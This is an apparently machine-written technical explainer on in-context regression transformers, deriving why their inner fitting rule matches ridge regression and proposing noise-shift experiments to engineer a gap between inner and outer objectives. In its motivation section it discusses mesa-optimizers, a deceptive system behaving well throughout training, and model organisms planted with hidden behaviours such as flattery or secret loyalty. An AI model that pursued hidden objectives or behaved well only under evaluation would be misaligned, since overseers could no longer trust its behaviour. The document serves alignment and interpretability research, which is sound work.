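# Engineering a difference between inner and outer objectives in in-context regression transformers

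## In-context regression and the two objectives

In-context regression is the task of predicting a numerical label for a new input from a few labelled examples in a neural network's prompt, while the network's weights stay fixed. It is a controlled version of in-context learning, which lets a large language model translate a French word after seeing two or three translated pairs. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set out the design for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It replaced words with vectors and numbers so that, for every prompt, a textbook method can compute an answer to compare with the network's.

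Training adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce prediction error over millions of prompts. Within one prompt, the trained transformer may in effect solve a second, much smaller optimization problem by finding the linear rule that best fits the examples. AI safety researchers are interested in these two optimizations because a network could in principle optimize something other than the objective it was trained on. In regression, both objectives are short formulas, which makes it a natural setting for deliberately trying to make them differ.

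### One training sequence

Each training sequence starts from a hidden weight vector w, a list of d numbers. A program draws w at random from the task prior, usually a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ² in every coordinate. It then draws n inputs x_1, ..., x_n, each also a list of d numbers, and labels them by the rule

y_i = w·x_i + ε_i,

where w·x_i is the dot product and ε_i is Gaussian noise of variance σ². The n labelled pairs are the context, and w is the task. The program adds one more input, the query x_q, and withholds its label y_q. From the context and the query the network computes a single number, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and y_q. For the next sequence the program draws a new w, so nothing specific to the old one is of further use.

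Garg and colleagues worked in d = 20 dimensions with τ² = 1 and no noise. They trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts, each with its own weight vector, for a total of 32 million weight vectors. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used 8 dimensions, sequences of 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25. Both groups scored a prediction at every position, so each prompt contains a problem with no examples, one with a single example, and so on up to the full length. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, scored only the final query, which is simpler.

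### What the transformer computes

A transformer passes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through a stack of layers. The central part of each layer is attention, which multiplies each token by learned matrices to get a query (unrelated to the query input), a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token it may draw on. A function called the softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the values to the token. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax, which makes the layer simple enough to analyse on paper. Von Oswald, Niklasson and their co-workers constructed matrices with which one such layer performs a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

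Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave the network separate tokens for x_i and y_i, padded with zeros to equal length. Other studies join each pair into a single token and put a zero where the query's label would go. The architecture has no built-in instruction to fit a line in either format, so any fitting rule must come from the trained weights, θ.

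### Least squares and ridge regression

Let v be a candidate for the hidden w. Least squares scores v by its total squared error on the context,

Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)²,

and chooses the v with the lowest score. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y is the column of labels, the solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The inverse requires at least d examples. With fewer, infinitely many candidates fit equally well, and the usual convention, which Garg and colleagues follow in their baseline, is to take the shortest.

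Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights:

Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)² + λ‖v‖².

Here ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v, and the penalty λ sets how much they cost. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)v = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

v = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

For any λ above zero, this solution exists and is unique, even with a single example. A large λ pulls the solution towards zero, and as λ shrinks, it approaches least squares. The best λ increases with the noise in the labels and decreases with the spread of the tasks. For Gaussian tasks and Gaussian noise, it is σ²/τ². In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, τ² = 1, so the best ridge penalty equals the noise variance, 0.25.

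A case small enough to do by hand has d = 2, n = 3 and τ² = σ² = 1, so that the best penalty is λ = 1. Suppose the hidden task is w = (1.5, −0.5) and the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Without noise the labels would be 1.5, −0.5 and 1. Noise of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 turns them into 3, 0 and 0. Then XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and Xᵀy = (3, 0). Writing v = (a, b), least squares has to solve

2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0,

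which gives v = (2, −1). Ridge regression with λ = 1 adds one to each diagonal entry:

3a + b = 3 and a + 3b = 0,

with solution v = (1.125, −0.375).

On the three examples, the least-squares answer has a total squared error of 3, while the true w has 3.5. The least-squares answer has a lower error than the weights that generated the data because it fits part of the noise. Under the ridge objective, the ridge solution scores 5.625, the true w scores 6 and the least-squares answer scores 8.

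For the query (1, −1), whose label before noise is 2, least squares predicts 3 and ridge predicts 1.5, so ridge is closer. For the query (2, 1), whose label before noise is 2.5, least squares predicts 3 and ridge predicts 1.875, so least squares is closer. We can't tell which rule is better from one query in one context. Training compares rules by their average error over a very large number of contexts and queries.

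### Base objective and mesa-objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for optimization at two levels. A base optimizer searches for a good network, and the base objective is the criterion it uses. If the learned algorithm it finds also carries out an optimization, that algorithm is a mesa-optimizer (mesa is Greek for "below", the counterpart of meta), and the criterion it applies is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

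Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the two objectives. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward there, but they behave differently once the doors are blue. Evolution and human beings are the more familiar analogy. The recent textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the two objectives have to agree only on the training data. Outer alignment, the fit between the base objective and what the programmers wanted, is hardly a problem in regression, where accurate prediction is all anyone wants from the network.

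| Term | Counterpart in in-context regression |
|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Gradient descent on the network's weights θ |
| Base objective, or outer objective | Squared error on the query, averaged over tasks, inputs and noise |
| Learned algorithm | The trained transformer, as a rule from context and query to prediction |
| Mesa-optimizer | The same transformer, if its forward pass carries out an optimization over candidate weights v |
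| Mesa-objective, or inner objective | A score for v on one context, such as the ridge objective |
| Inner alignment | Agreement between the predictions that the inner objective favours and those that the outer objective rewards |

The inner and outer objectives are always different functions. The outer objective takes θ, which is 9.5 million numbers in Garg and colleagues' transformer, and returns an average over the whole training distribution. The inner objective takes a single candidate v, 20 numbers in their setup, and returns a score on one context. The outer objective also depends on the query's label, which the network does not have when it makes its prediction, and the penalty λ‖v‖² does not appear in the training loss. Saying that the objectives "match" can therefore only be a claim about their minimizers, roughly that predictions from the inner objective's minimizer also achieve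 the lowest outer loss.

Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as one optimization nested in another: the base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, and that policy is itself the one that scores best on the mesa-objective. For regression this becomes

θ* = argmin over θ of E[(v_θ·x_q − y_q)²], where v_θ = argmin over v of the inner objective on the context.

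In the simplest case, θ is a single number, the ridge penalty λ. Training then selects the penalty whose ridge fits predict queries best. Akyürek and colleagues point out that older work on meta-learning, or learning to learn, built the inner procedure in by hand. An in-context learner has no such explicit part, so researchers have to discover its inner objective.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, apply the same vocabulary to networks that predict the next element of a sequence. Their base objective is the prediction error over all sequences, and their mesa-objective is the squared error of a linear model on the part of one sequence seen so far, with an optional ridge term. (They write that term with a factor of 1/λ, so a large λ in their notation means a weak penalty.)

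For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through possibilities and scores them against an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search. By this standard, a transformer whose predictions coincide with ridge regression might not be a mesa-optimizer, since it could evaluate the closed-form solution directly without comparing different values of v. It is therefore safer to use "inner objective" in a weaker sense, to mean the function, determined by the context, whose minimizer the predictions follow. Determining whether the network also represents that function requires evidence from inside the network.

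There is some reason to expect optimization inside a network trained this way. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization in total, and it costs f(x) bits to produce an algorithm that can apply x bits of its own to each situation. Every situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. As N grows, the first term fades and the second does not, so the advantage shifts towards algorithms that do the work at run time. Regression with a fresh w in every sequence is close to the limiting case, because stored answers to old tasks are nearly worthless. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it has nothing to say about which objective the resulting algorithm will have. They also expected that inducing mesa-optimization in the systems of 2019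 would take an artificial setup designed for the purpose, which is a fair description of in-context regression.

### Why anyone would want a mismatch

The practical motive is to test methods that detect what a network optimizes. *High level interpretability detecting an AIs objectives* argues that behaviour alone cannot reveal a system's objective with confidence, partly because a deceptive system could behave well throughout training. The alternative is to read the objective from the network's internal activations. The paper's experiments used probes, small models trained to recover some quantity from activations, to look for the position of a piece of cheese inside networks that solve mazes. The probes recovered the position in the network trained to reach the cheese, but it was unclear which layers held the objective, so a good probe score could not show that the probe had located the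 objective. The problem is circular because checking a detector requires networks with known objectives, and for most trained networks the only way to know the objective is to use a detector.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal from Anthropic, suggests addressing this problem by starting with models whose flaw is known because someone designed it in. Most such model organisms today are language models with a planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and measured how often an auditing agent could correctly name the behaviour. The ground truth there is a short description in English, and nobody can write down the function, if there is one, that a flattering language model minimizes.

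How a quirk is planted also affects the test. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained the same quirks into models by seven methods and found that how easily a quirk could be detected depended strongly on the training method, even among models that showed the quirk about equally often. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, add that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that results from a damaged model may not carry over to the models people want to inspect.

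Other researchers have sought firmer ground truth. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compile human-readable programs directly into transformer weights, so the structure is known exactly, though no training process produced it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) describes training models to imitate each step of a hand-coded optimizer descending a known loss function, which it presents as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer. In-context regression transformers, by contrast, learn through ordinary gradient descent without any demonstration of the fitting procedure, and the leading candidates for their inner objective are formulas with one adjustable number.

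The test requires a network whose objective is known and differs from the one that best serves the training loss. If the two are the same, a worthless detector could ignore the network, work out the best λ from the training distribution, and be right every time. That detector would be wrong about a network that fits its contexts with, for example, λ = 1 when 0.25 is the best value for its training data.

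## Training the baseline and why its inner objective agrees with the loss

Engineering a mismatch between the inner and outer objectives requires a baseline in which they agree. The standard recipe provides one by training on squared error, with Gaussian tasks of variance τ² and Gaussian label noise of fixed variance σ². A transformer that reaches the lowest possible loss under this recipe must make the same predictions as ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ².

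### From squared error to ridge regression

Fix one context and one query. Many weight vectors could have produced the labels in the context, so the query's label y_q remains uncertain. Let m be its mean given the context and the query, and V its variance. If the network predicts ŷ, the expected squared error is

E[(y_q − ŷ)² | context, x_q] = V + (m − ŷ)².

The prediction affects only the second term, which is zero when ŷ = m. The training loss averages this quantity over contexts and queries, so a network that always outputs m has the lowest possible loss. Raventós and colleagues apply the argument separately to each position in a sequence, which covers networks that predict after every example.

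The number m is a posterior mean. Bayes' rule combines the task prior with the evidence in the context to give the posterior, a distribution over the weight vectors that could have produced the labels. Noise on the query averages to zero, so m is the mean of that distribution multiplied by x_q.

The Gaussian assumptions turn this mean into a formula. A candidate v has prior density proportional to exp(−‖v‖²/2τ²), and the labels have density proportional to exp(−Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)²/2σ²) if v is the true task. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² leaves, apart from a constant,

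Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)² + (σ²/τ²)‖v‖²,

which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². Its minimizer is the most probable v. Because the expression is quadratic in v, the posterior is itself Gaussian, and the peak of a Gaussian is also its mean. The ridge solution is therefore the posterior mean. The penalty does not depend on n, so a single inner objective covers contexts of every length, provided that it sums the squared errors and does not average them.

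*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the same result for a Gaussian prior with any mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The penalty becomes σ²(v − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(v − μ₀), which shrinks the solution towards μ₀ instead of zero, most strongly along directions in which the training tasks vary little.

In the three-example context worked by hand earlier, least squares came closer than ridge to the true value for the query (2, 1). Averaged over every w that could have produced the same labels, weighted by its posterior probability, ridge does better. In the Gaussian case

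V = σ²(1 + x_qᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x_q),

which is 2.375 for this query, and that is ridge's expected squared error. The least-squares prediction lies 1.125 away from the ridge prediction, which adds 1.125² and brings its expected error to 3.64. For the query (1, −1) the two figures are 2 and 4.25.

### What counts as a match

The objectives match only if the inner objective's minimizer reaches the lowest outer loss that any rule could achieve on the training distribution. That loss is above zero because no network can remove V. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the loss into the posterior variance, which no model can reduce, and the Bayes gap, which measures the model's distance from the best predictor. A perfect match means a Bayes gap of zero. They bound this gap for a simplified transformer with uniform attention, in terms of the number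 and length of the training prompts.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) note in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a trained transformer equals the Bayesian predictor only with sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization. Real networks only approximate this predictor, so a baseline run needs a tolerance for the gap, set before anyone looks for a mismatch between the inner and outer objectives.

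The inner objective depends on the noise variance σ² and the task variance τ² only through their ratio, λ = σ²/τ². Training with σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 1 gives λ = 0.25, and so does training with σ² = 1 and τ² = 4. The second dataset is the first with every label doubled, so its loss values are four times as large, but the fitting rule is the same. Noise on the query's label doesn't affect the rule because, as *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) points out, it only adds a constant to the loss.

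Priors that differ in more than scale can also be hard to tell apart. Aswadi and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with one observation, the input (1, 1) with label 1. A Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior, which puts extra probability on weights at or near zero, both give the posterior mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict zero for the query (1, −1). However, the predicted distribution of the label has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior. Agreement with ridge on some contexts is therefore weak evidence about which prior a network has learned. The inner objective, as defined here, concerns only the point predictions.

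### Where the inner squared error comes from

Both objectives contain squared error, but the derivation shows that the inner squared error comes from the Gaussian density of the label noise, not from the outer objective. The penalty comes from the Gaussian density of the tasks. The training loss determines only which summary of the posterior the network should output.

If training uses absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median of y_q given the context. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give the full distribution of the label for Gaussian process regression, which generalizes this setup to hidden functions that need not be linear. That distribution is Gaussian, so its median equals its mean, and absolute-error training on Gaussian data has the same target, the ridge solution with the same λ.

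A quantile loss charges different rates for predictions that are too high and too low, and the best prediction under it is a chosen percentile of the label's distribution. For the 90th percentile this is

m + 1.28√V.

In the three-example context, the prediction for the query (1, −1) rises from 1.5 to 3.31, and that for (2, 1) rises from 1.875 to 3.85. The offset differs between the queries because V depends on the query and the context's inputs, but not on the context's labels. A network trained this way still has to compute the ridge fit and then adds a margin, so a different penalty would not explain its predictions.

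Other training losses require the model to output more than one number. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) trains a transformer to output a prediction and an uncertainty, and proves that the pair converges to the Bayes-optimal pair given a rich enough class of functions and unlimited data. Kang and colleagues study networks that output a whole distribution, trained on the negative log-probability of the true label, and show that the mean and variance of the target distribution both come from ridge problems whose penalty is the noise variance.

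Changing the noise has a much larger effect. Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and its log-density contains absolute errors instead of squared ones. The posterior mean then gives less weight to outlying labels, and a network trained on squared error should learn to do the same. According to *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ² has the lowest mean squared error among estimators that are linear in the labels, even when the distributions are not Gaussian. A transformer can do better because it isn't limited to linear estimators.

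The task prior matters in the same way. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) mixes noiseless tasks that use all d dimensions with tasks that use only d/2. The best predictor averages the least-squares solutions for the two dimensionalities, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and no single ridge penalty reproduces it. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) treats linear regression with a Gaussian prior and with a sparse prior as two different function classes. Even in a Gaussian setup, ridge with a fixed penalty is the best estimator only for a known noise level, so the setup loses its simple objective if σ² varies from sequence to sequence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern that the training distribution shapes the algorithm a network learns to run in context.

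### One gradient step in one attention layer

None of this explains how attention could compute such a fit. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) divides the theory of in-context learning into work that treats the transformer as approximating a Bayes rule and work that treats it as an algorithm running on the context. The best-known result of the second kind is the one-layer construction by von Oswald and colleagues mentioned earlier.

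Each example is a token (x_i, y_i), and the query is the token (x_q, 0). In the simplest version of the construction, the fit starts from v = 0.

1. The key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and erase the label. The attention score between example i and the query is therefore x_i·x_q.
2. The value matrix erases the input and flips the sign of the label, which gives (0, −y_i).
3. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and scales the sum by η/n, where η is a learning rate stored in the weights. The label slot of the query token now holds −(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q).
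4. The output step flips the sign again and reads off the prediction.

One step of gradient descent from v = 0 on the average loss (1/2n) Σ_i (v·x_i − y_i)² gives the same prediction as the layer. The gradient at v = 0 is −(1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, so a step with learning rate η gives v = (η/n) Xᵀy and the prediction v·x_q. The vector v does not appear in the layer. To start from a different v, the construction changes the value matrix so that each value contains the current error v·x_i − y_i.

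Von Oswald and his colleagues also trained such layers from random weights, on noiseless problems with 10 dimensions and 10 examples. On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layers' predictions closely matched those of the construction. The weight matrices also visibly matched after correcting for one arbitrary scale factor, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The match held when they rescaled the inputs or the tasks beyond the training range. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs alone, but it covers one layer without a softmax, and they left noisy labels to later work. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the construction and warns that practical transformers violate its assumptions, so it should not be used to explain what they do.

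One gradient descent step from zero also doesn't give the ridge regression solution. In the three-example context, Xᵀy = (3, 0), so a single step can only produce a multiple of (1, 0), and no learning rate gives the ridge solution (1.125, −0.375).

### What the loss selects when one layer is all there is

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, worked out what the training loss favours in this restricted network. They drew inputs and tasks from standard Gaussians and added noise of variance σ², so the ideal penalty is σ². Their Lemma 1 rewrites the training loss as

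L = C + E‖v_layer − v_ridge‖²,

where v_layer is the weight vector implied by the layer's predictions, v_ridge is the ridge solution for the same context, and C is a constant that the layer cannot influence. The proof begins with the split into V and (m − ŷ)². Averaging over queries with identity covariance then turns the squared difference between two predictions into the squared distance between two weight vectors. Training on the loss is thus equivalent to regression onto the ridge solution, although no ridge solution ever appears in the data.

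The layer cannot reach that target. Its implied weights are a polynomial in the context's inputs and labels, whereas ridge requires the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I. Theorem 1 identifies the closest it can get. Every global minimum of the loss outputs η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q), one gradient step on least squares, with

η = E[v_ridge·Xᵀy] / E[‖Xᵀy‖²].

(This η absorbs the factor 1/n from the earlier construction.) The proof relies on two symmetries. Flipping the signs of both the task and the noise leaves the distribution of problems unchanged, and so does rotating the inputs. Together, these symmetries leave only one free parameter.

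For Gaussian inputs the two expectations have simple values. The numerator is nd and the denominator is nd(n + d + 1 + σ²), so

η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²).

If a context's inputs satisfy XᵀX = nI, ridge gives Xᵀy/(n + σ²), while the layer gives Xᵀy/(n + d + 1 + σ²). The layer therefore behaves like ridge with a penalty of σ² + d + 1. With d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, that penalty is 9.25 instead of 0.25. The extra shrinkage helps on average, because one step cannot correct for chance correlations among the inputs and a smaller step limits the resulting error. However, a perfectly trained one-layer network still has a Bayes gap, even though it has the lowest loss for its architecture. This makes it a poor baseline for experiments on λ, because its apparent penalty is far from σ²/τ² before anyone has tried to create a mismatch.

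The gap closes as contexts grow, because n eventually becomes much larger than d + 1. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends this to softmax attention, which behaves like linear attention on long prompts. Training softmax attention by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, approaches the lowest possible risk of the infinite-prompt problem.

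The distribution of the inputs also affects the algorithm. When the inputs have covariance Σ and the tasks have covariance Σ⁻¹, Mahankali and colleagues find that the best layer performs a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by Σ⁻¹ to even out the directions. Certain nonlinear labels still lead to a plain gradient step on least squares. Theorem 1 describes the minimum but does not prove that training reaches it. Zhang and co-workers independently prove this for gradient flow, in work that Mahankali's group discusses.

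### Conditions for autoregressive training

Language models are trained autoregressively, to predict each element of a sequence from the ones before it. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a one-layer linear transformer trained this way becomes a mesa-optimizer. The sequences follow x_{t+1} = Wx_t without noise, where W is a hidden diagonal matrix that changes the phase of each coordinate but not its magnitude. W serves as the task, and the sequence so far is the context.

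They proved that gradient flow leads to one gradient step on the least-squares problem for W under two conditions. First, the relevant weight matrices must start as multiples of the identity. Second, under the distribution of the first token, products in which some coordinate appears only to the first power must average to zero, and certain fourth- and sixth-order averages must be finite. Independent coordinates from one zero-mean distribution with finite moments satisfy the second condition. If the first token is fixed at all ones, training does not arrive at plain gradient descent, and simulations suggest that it arrives at a preconditioned version.

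Even when the step emerges, it may predict badly. If the first token is Gaussian with variance σ², the expected ratio of the prediction to the true next token tends to 1/5 as the training sequences grow longer. This is because the learned step size tends to the ratio of the token's fourth moment to its sixth, 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²), and the context multiplies this by the average squared coordinate, σ². Simulations with five-dimensional sequences of length 100 matched this result. Zheng and colleagues show that, given the first set of conditions, the prediction is right if and only if the step size exactly cancels the scaling introduced by the context. A first token with a single nonzero entry of fixed size meets this requirement, but the common distributions do not.

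The failure comes from taking only one optimization step, not from the inner objective. These sequences have no noise, so a full least-squares fit to a long enough context would recover W and predict the next token exactly. A network can therefore have a high outer loss because it minimizes the right inner objective badly, and an experiment that treats any excess loss as a sign of divergence would mistake poor optimization for a different objective. Using labelled regression examples with a deep network avoids most of this difficulty.

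### Deep transformers and the ridge penalty

With more layers, attention can get close to the ridge solution itself. The construction by Kang and colleagues repeats one update in every layer, which for linear functions with τ² = 1 reads

v ← (1 − ησ²)v + η Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)x_i.

The sum is a gradient step on the squared errors, and the factor 1 − ησ² shrinks v slightly at each step. Together they perform gradient descent on the ridge objective with λ = σ². The shrinkage factor is part of the layer's weights, so the noise level is fixed in the network rather than estimated from the prompt. In the three-example context with η = 0.25, the first three updates from zero give (0.75, 0), (0.94, −0.19) and (1.03, −0.28). The remaining distance to (1.125, −0.375) halves with each further layer, an example of the exponential convergence that Kang's group proves.

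A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) also bounds the excess loss after pretraining on a finite number of sequences. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of training sequences grows. Another, of order dσ²/n, shrinks as the context gets longer, at the usual rate for linear regression.

Akyürek and colleagues provide the most direct experimental evidence on λ. They trained transformers on 8-dimensional problems with 40 pairs per sequence, varied both the noise variance σ² and the task variance τ², and compared each network's predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties. The best-fitting penalty increased with the noise. For every combination of σ² and τ² they tried, it was also the penalty with the lowest expected loss, in agreement with the formula σ²/τ². Without noise, the networks' predictions matched those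 of least squares to within a squared difference of 0.01, scaled by dimension. On contexts with fewer than 8 examples, they followed the least-squares solution with the smallest norm, which is the limit of ridge as λ goes to zero.

This experiment supports the Bayesian account well because the researchers varied the prior and the noise, and the penalty changed as predicted. They also measured disagreement on contexts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the choice of penalty has the most influence. However, picking the best fit from a short list of penalties gives only a rough estimate of λ, and the match held for high-capacity networks, while shallower ones followed other rules. The experiment also doesn't show how the networks reach the solution. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that their convergence resembles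 Newton's method more than gradient descent, including on noisy data, but both methods lead to the same minimizer.

### The shrinkage formula

A special case makes the cost of a wrong penalty easy to calculate. Suppose that XᵀX = nI, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated across the context and each has an average square of one. This needs n ≥ d, and it is approximately true of standard Gaussian inputs when n is much larger than d. Least squares then gives Xᵀy/n, which equals the true w plus noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate. Ridge gives Xᵀy/(n + λ), which is the least-squares solution multiplied by

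s = n/(n + λ).

The error in one coordinate has two sources. Shrinking removes a fraction 1 − s of the true weight, whose variance is τ², and it scales the noise by s. The expected squared error per dimension is therefore

(1 − s)²τ² + s²σ²/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s* = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) = n/(n + σ²/τ²). The best penalty is again σ²/τ², this time without Bayes' rule. The minimum error is σ²/(n + σ²/τ²), and any other choice of s adds

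(τ² + σ²/n)(s − s*)².

This added term is the Bayes gap per dimension, and the minimum is the posterior variance per dimension. Multiplying the minimum by d gives the trace of the posterior covariance. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses the same expression for the lowest achievable error in a related limit, where contexts become infinitely long while σ²/n stays fixed.

With τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the errors per dimension are as follows.

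| Penalty λ | s at n = 8 | Error at n = 8 | s at n = 16 | Error at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1 | 0.0313 | 1 | 0.0156 |
| 0.25 (best) | 0.970 | 0.0303 | 0.985 | 0.0154 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.0370 | 0.941 | 0.0173 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.1250 | 0.800 | 0.0500 |

At n = 16, least squares is less than 2 per cent worse than the best ridge rule, and a fourfold error in the penalty makes predictions about 12 per cent worse. In eight dimensions, the same error raises the total loss only from 0.373 to 0.388 once the unavoidable noise on the query's label is included. A low training loss on long contexts is therefore weak evidence of which penalty a network has learned.

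### A checklist for the baseline

- Data: use d = 8 with standard Gaussian inputs, τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, all constant throughout training, so that the target is λ = 0.25. Draw new tasks, inputs and noise at every step. Aswadi and colleagues likewise use a fresh batch each time, so no sequence ever recurs.
- Architecture: start with the 16 layers, width of 512 and 4 attention heads that Akyürek and colleagues selected on validation loss, from depths of 1 to 16 layers, widths of 16 to 1,024 and up to 8 heads. Keep single linear layers for questions that need exact theory, and compare them with one gradient step instead of ridge.
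- Training length: plan for about 500,000 steps on sequences of 40 pairs, as in the same experiments, and stop only when the loss has levelled off near its theoretical floor at every context length. With no examples the floor is dτ² + σ² = 8.25. For longer contexts, average the formula for V over simulated contexts and queries.
- Reference predictors: include ridge at 0.25, ridge at penalties well above and below it, shortest-solution least squares, and one gradient step with a tuned learning rate. If the training tasks come from a finite list, add dMMSE, the Bayes-optimal predictor for that list. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) uses both a discrete-prior estimator and optimal ridge as benchmarks.
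- Pilot test: check the code on a problem small enough to train quickly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses three dimensions, six context pairs and noise of variance 0.25, and compares the network's output with the exact Bayesian distribution.
- Controls: retrain with σ² = 1 and τ² = 4, which should leave the best-fitting penalty at 0.25, and with σ² = 1 and τ² = 1, which should move it to 1.

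## Changing the noise level between training and test

The simplest way to make a baseline network's penalty wrong is to keep its weights fixed and change the noise in its contexts. The best penalty is σ²/τ², so a network that learned to fit with λ = 0.25 has the wrong penalty when the label noise has variance 4. Its inner objective still minimizes the training loss but diverges from the loss on the test distribution, as in the maze example once the doors are blue.

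The experiment has four steps.

1. Train at one noise variance until the network's predictions match ridge regression with the corresponding penalty.
2. Freeze the weights and draw new contexts at another noise variance, keeping τ² and the distribution of the inputs as they were.
3. On the same contexts, compute the predictions of ridge regression with the old penalty and with the new one.
4. Score all three against the noiseless label w·x_q. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, also leave the noise off the query's label when they test.

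If the network's predictions still match the old penalty after the noise level changes, its inner objective has diverged from the test loss. If they match the new penalty, the network has adapted. If they match neither, the change has stopped the network from following the fitting rule, and the experimenter no longer knows its inner objective.

### The cost in each direction

Take n = 16 and τ² = 1. By the shrinkage formula, a network trained at σ² = 0.25 multiplies the least-squares solution by 16/16.25 = 0.985. At σ² = 4 the best factor is 16/20 = 0.8. The network's error per dimension on the noisier contexts is

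0.015² + 0.985² × 4/16 = 0.243,

against an optimum of 0.200. In the other direction, a network trained at 4 and tested at 0.25 has an error of

0.2² + 0.8² × 0.25/16 = 0.050,

against an optimum of 0.0154.

The first network's error is 21 per cent above the optimum, while the second's is more than three times the optimum. In absolute terms, they exceed the optimum by similar amounts, 0.043 and 0.035, because each network uses the factor that would suit the other. The proportions differ because the optimum is much lower in the second case. At variance 4, even the best rule makes large errors, and fitting a little extra noise increases them only modestly. At variance 0.25, the context determines w almost exactly, but the network still removes a fifth of every weight, which alone adds 0.04 to the error no matter how little noise the labels contain.

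Both figures assume that XᵀX = nI, so they understate the effect for random Gaussian inputs, which cover some directions poorly. The penalty matters most in those directions. For n = 2d, the standard large-dimension approximation gives about 0.45 in the first case, compared with an optimum of 0.28, and 0.12 in the second, compared with 0.03.

### Networks trained at one noise level

*Transformers as Statisticians* describes almost exactly this experiment. Its tasks have 20 dimensions and variance 1/20, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5, so the best ridge penalties are 0.2 and 5 respectively. Transformers trained at one noise level came close to the best ridge predictor at that level but were suboptimal at the other, at every position in sequences of 40 examples. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise finds that a transformer trained without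 noise performs notably worse when the test labels have standard Gaussian noise.

Cheng's group trained transformers on 20-dimensional problems at noise levels σ from 0 to 1 and tested each at several levels. When the test noise was above about 0.5, networks trained on noisy labels clearly beat those trained on clean or nearly clean ones. On clean contexts, the larger networks trained with heavy noise did about as well as networks trained without noise, and only a tiny three-layer model did much worse.

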